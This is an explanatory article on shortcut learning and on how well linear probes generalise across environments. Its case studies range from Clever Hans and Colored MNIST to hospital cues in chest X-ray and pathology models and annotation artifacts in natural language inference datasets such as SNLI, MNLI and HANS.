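# Shortcut learning in neural networks and whether probes generalise across environments

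## What shortcuts, probes and environments are

Shortcut learning happens when a system learns to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, instead of the property its trainers had in mind. The system does well as long as the cue accompanies the answer, and fails when it doesn't. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, and so do probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to find out what the network represents. Developers have also begun to use probes to monitor language models.

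Clever Hans was a horse whose owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to add, read, spell and tell the date, and to answer by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none. Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, then ran further tests and published them in *Clever Hans* (1907). When Pfungst tested him with numerals on cards, Hans answered correctly in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew each other's numbers.

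Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He gave the correct answer in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders was less clear because the horse strained to look past them and may often have succeeded. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen anything, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that he needed no visual cue. Hans was watching for a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst found that he could also control the tapping by making the movement on purpose.

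In machine learning, *Clever Hans* behaviour corresponds to what *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines as a shortcut. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a winning entry in an image-recognition competition that often relied on the context of a picture and missed the object in it.

### Rules that pass the wrong test

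*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a set of pictures, each with a star or a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

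Many rules fail even on the training pictures. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. A rule that memorises the training pictures does better on them but fails on new ones from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts, such as going by location or counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), also work on new pictures from that source. Only the intended rule, which goes by shape, still works when the objects move or change size. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on the pictures, and it learnt location. It did no better than guessing on pictures with the locations changed.

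In this example, a test on data from the training source (an in-distribution test), however large, cannot show whether the network uses location or shape. That requires a test on data from elsewhere (an out-of-distribution test). Shape is the correct answer only because people intend it; nothing in the training pictures makes it so. The location rule also generalises well to new pictures, but not in the way people intended.

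### Environments and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats each set of circumstances under which people collect data as an environment $e$ with its own joint distribution $P_e(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. An environment can be a hospital, a dataset, a year or a way of formatting prompts. In the paper's illustration, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, as do 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, and it fails for a cow on a beach.

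A spurious feature is a property $a$ of the input whose relation to the label, $P_e(y \mid a)$, changes with the environment $e$. If the label itself becomes rarer, $P_e(y \mid a)$ shifts for any imperfect feature, including the intended one, so a fair comparison keeps the balance of labels fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this change with a small regression in which $y$ is $x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ is $y$ plus noise, so that $x_2$ is a consequence of $y$. The best coefficient for predicting $y$ from $x_1$ alone is 1 in every environment, but for $x_2$ alone it is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\sigma^2$ is a variance that differs between environments. This coefficient is about 0.95 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.98 when it is 20. Researchers commonly pool and shuffle their data before splitting off a test set, which hides what varied from source to source.

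Suppose two labels are equally common, and in training a cue agrees with the label 95% of the time. The intended feature is harder to detect, and a rule that uses it is right 90% of the time in every environment, including training. The cue agrees with the label 50% of the time in one new environment and 10% of the time in another.

| Environment | Accuracy, cue only | Accuracy, intended feature only |
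|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% | 90% |
| Cue unrelated to the label | 50% | 90% |
| Cue mostly reversed | 10% | 90% |

The shortcut scores five points higher than the intended feature on any same-source test, so a developer who chooses by test score will choose the shortcut. Having both signals available does not help. If their errors are independent given the label, they disagree in 14% of training cases, with the cue right in 9.5% of all cases ($0.95 \times 0.10$) and the intended feature right in 4.5% ($0.05 \times 0.90$). The most accurate possible classifier for these data therefore always gives the same answer as the cue, so a learning algorithm can arrive at the shortcut without being flawed. In the reversed environment, the signals disagree in 82% of cases, with the cue right in 1% of all cases and the intended feature right in 81%.

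The 95% average also doesn't show which cases the rule gets wrong. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and looks at the error in the worst group. The cue-only rule has 0% accuracy in its worst group even on the training data, because it misclassifies every case where the cue and label disagree.

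Colored MNIST recreates this situation with handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits below five from the rest, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how the dataset is built. The designers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then colour the digits red or green so that colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in another and 90% in the test environment. A model trained in the ordinary way learns to rely on colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calculates that, in a simplified version with two binary inputs, the ordinary predictor is wrong 90% of the time once the colour correlation reverses.

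### Activations and linear probes

As a neural network processes an input it computes vectors of numbers, layer after layer. These are its activations. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, while they keep the network itself frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

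$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The vector $w$ is the probe direction: activations that differ only at right angles to it receive the same score.

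Probes are kept linear so that they measure how accessible a property is, which is narrower than whether it is present. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can contain more information about the label than the input did. Yet when they put linear probes into ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The deeper layers held no new information about the label, but a linear classifier could use more of what was there. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as raw code, which contains the same information but doesn't let a person quickly recognise the lion.

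A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off score that separates "yes" from "no". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. If all scores shift in a new environment, a probe can keep a high AUROC but lose accuracy because the old cut-off no longer fits.

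Accuracy and AUROC also differ in the worked example. With the cue and the intended feature each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, a logistic regression fitted to both gives the cue a weight of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ and the intended feature a weight of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Its accuracy in the three environments is 95%, 50% and 10%, the same as for the cue alone, while its AUROC is 0.99, 0.70 and 0.17. In the second environment, where the cue is uninformative, the classifier is right only half the time but still ranks examples better than chance. This is because the cue's larger weight determines every classification, but the intended feature still affects the scores. So accuracy at chance level in a new environment does not show that a probe failed to use the intended feature.

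Two other tools describe activations without using labels. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A probe can read a property perfectly even when the property lies along a component with little variance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. People can often name what an entry responds to, so they can use the entries to inspect what a probe has learned to detect.

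### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's accuracy, even 97%, is hard to interpret without a baseline, because probes can also do well on random features. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make the general point that, given enough random features, a linear readout can recover almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for near-perfect recovery. One of the tests they propose is to train a probe on scenes drawn in one visual style and apply it to scenes with similar layouts in another.

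Another worry is that the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using the vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from 45 options, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control accuracy.

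A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have learnt nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The check also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. With linear probes, the first layer beat the second by 0.6 points of accuracy, but selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, was 5.4 points higher on the second.

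Control tasks have limitations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that reads out properties by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a random-tag control. By that measure it would be the least selective method compared, although the paper's other checks suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations cannot help with a random task. That seems fair, since a vector that identifies a word provides enough information to look up its tag. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences.

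A more serious gap is that selectivity cannot detect a probe's reliance on a shortcut, because random labels have no connection to the cue. A probe that reads only the cue from the worked example scores 95% on the real labels and, if it cannot memorise, about 50% on random ones, which gives it a selectivity of 45 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

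A control can test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will lead to a recovered answer. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone does not explain their success. Some other cue still might, and this kind of control can only test for cues that someone has thought of.

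Even when a probe has found the intended property, the network may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models.

### Why a probe fails in a new environment

If a probe trained in environment A does badly in environment B, it may have relied on a spurious feature even though the intended one was also readable, especially as linear classifiers tend to favour whatever is easiest to fit. One way to check is to train a single probe on A and B together. In the worked example, pooling equal amounts of data from the training environment and the reversed one makes the cue agree with the label 52.5% of the time. The cue's weight drops from 2.94 to 0.10, and the intended feature, whose weight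 is still 2.20, decides every case. The new probe scores 90% in both environments. This check works only if the pool includes an environment where the cue fails. When the two training environments of Colored MNIST are pooled, colour still matches the label 85% of the time, more often than shape does.

A probe trained only on B is weaker evidence for this diagnosis. Its success shows that something in B's activations predicts the label, but this could be a shortcut that works only in B.

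The network may also encode the property differently in the two environments. Then a probe trained on B works in B, but one trained on A does not, even if it found the intended feature in A. A joint probe should then do worse than two separate ones, though it can sometimes avoid this by adding the two directions together, because activations have thousands of dimensions. Testing the joint probe on a third environment not used in training is a useful safeguard.

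*Represented but misread* (2026) compares two versions of a model instead of two datasets. The researchers trained probes for a text's authorship on a base model and applied them to the same model after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and vice versa. Where they could test this, the probes transferred well at the positions of the text itself. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly. Probes trained and tested on the same version could still decode authorship there, though in several models less well after post-training. The paper concludes that post-training had reorganised the information at that position, whereas the transferred probes alone might have suggested that much of it was gone.

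The same caution applies when the text changes but the model does not. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that, in networks with random weights, frozen probes were right on 20.6 to 28.9% of trials with fresh numbered text, and on 11.1 to 12.2% once the researchers removed the numbering. Removing it also shortened the input and moved every later word, so the drop has more than one possible explanation. The paper notes that such a failure does not show that the information is missing.

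A probe trained in environment A sometimes scores poorly in environment B because the labels mean different things. Annotators in A may mark a half-truth as false, while annotators in B may mark it as true. The direct test is to relabel a sample from B by A's rules and score A's probe again. If the score recovers, the disagreement was between the annotators. Such disagreement also limits joint training. If two labelling rules disagree on 20% of inputs, and the same inputs are equally common in both environments, no single classifier can average more than 90% accuracy across them. Statistics alone will rarely show whether the labels' meaning has changed, so somebody has to read the annotation rules. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) distinguishes environments where $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes from those where only the mix of inputs does. A change in what the labels mean is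 of the first kind, but so is ordinary Colored MNIST, where the labels keep their meaning and only their link with colour changes.

With more than two environments, researchers can train a probe in each and test it in all the others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this across 16 combinations of prompting and training conditions, for probes that identify which of five concepts a model is hiding. It treats high accuracy in the other conditions as evidence that a probe is not tied to one condition. The accuracy does support that conclusion, but a probe that relies on a cue present in every environment would also pass. Similarly, Hans answered reliably for his owner, von Osten, for a Mr Schillings who had learnt to handle him, and eventually for Pfungst. This ruled out a private code between horse and owner, but Hans could still rely on a cue because all three men were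 jerking their heads.

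## Medical image models that recognised the hospital

A network that can identify which hospital an X-ray came from can often predict the diagnosis from that alone, because hospitals treat different patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The share of images labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

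Much of this difference was probably real. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But the labels also differed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### Pneumonia and the pooled hospitals

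The researchers trained the same type of image network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together, then tested each version on images it had not seen. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

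Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Their smaller drops in Indiana were not statistically significant, but those estimates are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

Within each hospital, the jointly trained network ranked patients about as well as the network trained there alone. The large improvement in its overall AUROC, to 0.931, came from comparing patients across hospitals. In the pooled data, 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai. If we draw one image from each group, 73% of the time the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and count as ties. Ranking by hospital alone therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test set for a rule that did not use the images.

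The hospital is also useful to a network that does examine the lungs. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds}(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{lungs}, \text{hospital}) = \text{odds}(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{hospital}) \times \frac{P(\text{lungs} \mid \text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{lungs} \mid \text{no pneumonia})}.$$

The first factor is about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. The most accurate classifier for the pooled data would therefore give an X-ray from Mount Sinai 43 times the odds of pneumonia that it would give an X-ray from NIH showing identical lungs. This adjustment is correct for those two hospitals, but it doesn't help rank patients within either one, and it is arbitrary for patients anywhere else.

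A network must recognise the hospital to use this cue. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. Heat maps showed that it relied strongly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which often differed between hospitals. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network assigned NIH a probability of at least 95% in an average of 35.7 regions, although in such a network a region's score also depends on the surrounding image.

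A single hospital can contain several environments. A network correctly identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images by hand.

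This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
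|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the rates diverged, its scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, so it is uncertain how much the imbalance hurt performance there. The widening gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is much stronger evidence, and I give it more weight than the original comparison of hospitals, where patients and labelling rules also differed.

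### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that a public repository had gathered from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Their negative images came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used.

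They also built a second dataset whose sources were more alike. Its negatives came from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its positives from several hospitals in the same regional system. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did much worse on the first, so collecting both classes from one region had not removed the problem.

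DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. The two datasets used different criteria for COVID-19. Images from published figures probably showed visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also remained when they used simpler models, including a linear probe on a network trained on everyday photographs.

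To find the cues, the researchers made attribution maps, which assign each pixel a share of the responsibility for the network's score. Their method, Expected Gradients, computes for pixel $i$ of image $x$

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $f$ is the network's score, $x'$ is a reference image drawn from the COVID-negative training images $D$, and $\alpha$ sets how far to blend from the reference to the real image. A pixel gets a large value if it differs from the reference and the score is sensitive to it along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. In one positive image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

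The researchers then trained a generative network to make COVID-19-negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually put the altered images in the class they had been made to resemble.

Editing images by hand gave more specific evidence. In one pair of images, swapping the left-right markers lowered the positive image's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 and raised the negative image's by 13.85, multiplying the negative image's odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds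 by 6.57.

### What these methods can miss

An external test misses any shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either one and pass the external test. They inferred that detecting disease accounts for only a minority of their networks' performance, because half of the performance was lost at new hospitals and some of the cues carried over, but they did not measure the share directly. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube could work at many hospitals and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

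A source classifier, like any probe, cannot show that the disease network uses the information the classifier detects. The classifier may also succeed because the hospitals have different patients.

Attribution maps show which pixels influenced a prediction, but not which property of those pixels mattered. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network has detected pneumonia, or the contrast and sharpness typical of one scanner. Such properties affect the whole image, so a map that highlights only the lungs does not rule out a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers designed to detect particular shortcuts and found that sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely accessible COVID-19 dataset. Three datasets curated by medical professionals showed neither shortcut.

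Editing an input is the most direct test of whether a cue affects the score, but researchers have to choose which cue to edit. An edit can also leave visible seams that change the score, so the comparison with random patches is important. A generative network can alter the image without anyone choosing a cue, but it changes lungs and markers together, so a reversed diagnosis doesn't show which change caused it.

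### Hospital signatures in pathology features

Pathology foundation models are large networks trained mostly without labels on images of stained tissue. They turn a small square of a microscope slide, called a patch, into a vector of features. Developers can then train a probe on those features to detect cancer and use the probe itself as the diagnostic tool.

The features of pathology foundation models can still reveal the hospital, despite varied training data. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine models. Linear probes distinguished two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly, and for most models they identified with over 90% accuracy which of five sites had supplied a lung-cancer patch. The researchers kept each patient's patches in a single split, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a patient from training.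 De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) also tested ten foundation models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Logistic regression identified the medical centre with 93 to 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 69 to 83%, although there were five options in each case.

Kömen and colleagues also measured how this affects a cancer probe. They trained linear probes on 30,000 patches from the two Dutch hospitals, half of them tumour and half normal. In the balanced training set, each hospital supplied equal numbers of both. In the others, tumours made up 67%, 83% or 100% of the first hospital's patches and 33%, 17% or 0% of the second's. In the test set, all the normal patches came from the first hospital and all the tumour patches from the second, the reverse of the most extreme training set.

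The linear probe's accuracy was above 90% after balanced training. It was already significantly lower when hospital and label coincided in 83% of the training examples, and it fell to roughly 20 to 50% when they always coincided. The balanced result shows that the probe could detect the tumour from these features, so missing information does not explain the failure. When hospital and label always coincided, tumour and hospital predicted the training labels equally well, and accuracy below 50% means that the hospital influenced the probe's predictions more than the tumour did.

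However, the experiment used only 12 slides for training and four for testing, with 2,500 patches per slide, and its five repetitions reused the same slides, so the exact accuracies might change considerably with other slides. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow lost somewhat less accuracy at the intermediate correlations, even though newer models generally carried stronger hospital signatures. A probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital is therefore a poor predictor of how badly a cancer probe will fail.

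The problem persists in more recent work. In June 2026, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reported on PathoROB, a benchmark its researchers developed with the pathology company Aignostics and others. Across 20 foundation models, the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

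### Which corrections help

Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every patch towards a common standard, helps only partly. After Kömen and colleagues applied it, probes for most models still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy on the Dutch data. Cancer probes trained on unbalanced data improved, but those trained on completely correlated data remained below chance. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later study by Kömen's group added batch correction, which adjusts the features themselves, and still found performance drops across centres.

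De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signature afterwards without introducing bias. Patients differ between centres, so the directions that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode biology. Kömen and colleagues found that hospital information was spread over many principal components, including the largest, so deleting a few would not separate it from other information.

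Another approach is to change the foundation model. Researchers often judge the result with a robustness index, which de Jong and colleagues introduced as

$$R_k = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same biological class}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same medical centre}},$$

counted over the $k = 50$ nearest neighbours of every patch. Only one of their ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. PathoROB uses a newer version of the index, so its values are not comparable with these.

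In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to make their features less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 clustered patches from five Dutch centres by centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Fine-tuning reversed this, although none of those centres had contributed training data. The improvement was uneven, and the older Phikon model's index on the same Dutch data rose only from 0.011 to 0.244. These are a company's results for its own method, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) likewise reports a higher index for every model it fine-tuned.

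Even if the index improves, a linear probe could still rely on differences between hospitals. The index depends on which patches lie close together, and directions with little variance barely affect that, but a linear probe can still use them. Repeating the experiment in which hospitals and labels are correlated, using the fine-tuned features, would be a more relevant check.

Changing the probe's training data is simpler where suitable data exist. In a study of soft-tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that several foundation models coped well with new stains and scanners, particularly when training included a few slides with varied staining. Balancing the labels within each hospital worked for both Zech's networks and Kömen's probes, and retraining a network's last layer on balanced data uses the same idea. But balancing requires both positive and negative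 examples from each source, which the early COVID-19 collections lacked. A language-model probe has the same problem if its harmful prompts all come from one dataset and its harmless ones from another.

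## Sentence-inference models that relied on shared words

The cue in the medical datasets came from the hospital that supplied the image, while in datasets for natural language inference it came from the people who wrote the sentences. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, includes the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock is an entailment, the hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, and the hypothesis that she isn't taking money for any of them is a contradiction.

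To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI (MNLI) contains about 430,000 pairs made in the same way, but with premises from ten genres of English.

### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat the most common label on six of them,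 and on one of those six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6%.

The giveaway words reflected the workers' habits. Negations such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction, general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment, and clauses that state a purpose with neutral sentences. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample answers had "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

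A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can get most of SNLI right without doing any inference, so a high score on SNLI is weak evidence that a model can do inference. A model given both sentences may still use the premise. A low score from a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't rule out shortcuts in a dataset, because some cues depend on both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of hypotheses that aren't entailed, and a classifier can't detect this without seeing the premise.

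Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full models depended on the giveaways by splitting the test pairs into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaways. The gap suggests some reliance, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons. A model that merely copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the second group, so the best model must have used other information too.

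Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis kept its cues to the original label. They found that models given both sentences could use the new premise to override those cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) examined more tasks and datasets and found that some models still rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data. The hypothesis-only test is therefore best used to check datasets, much as later researchers compare safety probes with classifiers that only count words.

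### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. They suspected that models use three heuristics to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis. The lexical overlap heuristic applies when all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, the subsequence heuristic when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic when it is a complete phrase or clause from the premise.

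These rules usually work in MNLI. Among the training pairs where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. The training set has 392,702 pairs, so relying on overlap adds very little to a model's training error.

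McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set with 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer on pairs from five templates and the wrong answer on pairs from another five. The team chose words that made every sentence plausible, since a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" as absurd. They also avoided verbs that were rare in the relevant constructions in MNLI. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the second covers both "neutral" and "contradiction".

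They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI. BERT, a pretrained language model then among the best at this task, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, with an example where each heuristic fails.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Accuracy where the heuristic works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
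| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT averaged 55% over the six groups, which is close to chance, because it was nearly perfect on half the pairs and scored 12% on the other half. It got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Three other models scored at most 11% in any group where the heuristic fails. People did better. Three linguists averaged 97%, and crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on both labels.

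Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so results on HANS alone cannot rule out that something else about these short, artificial sentences leads models to answer "entailment". They do show that BERT had not learned the intended rule.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the MNLI training set. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, and its MNLI score barely changed. BERT was evidently able to make the distinctions, but the original MNLI training set had too few examples that required them.

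Since BERT could have memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still got every subject-object swap right after training without any. But when they left out the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still included passive premises paired with hypotheses they did not entail, so BERT had probably learnt a new shortcut from it, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

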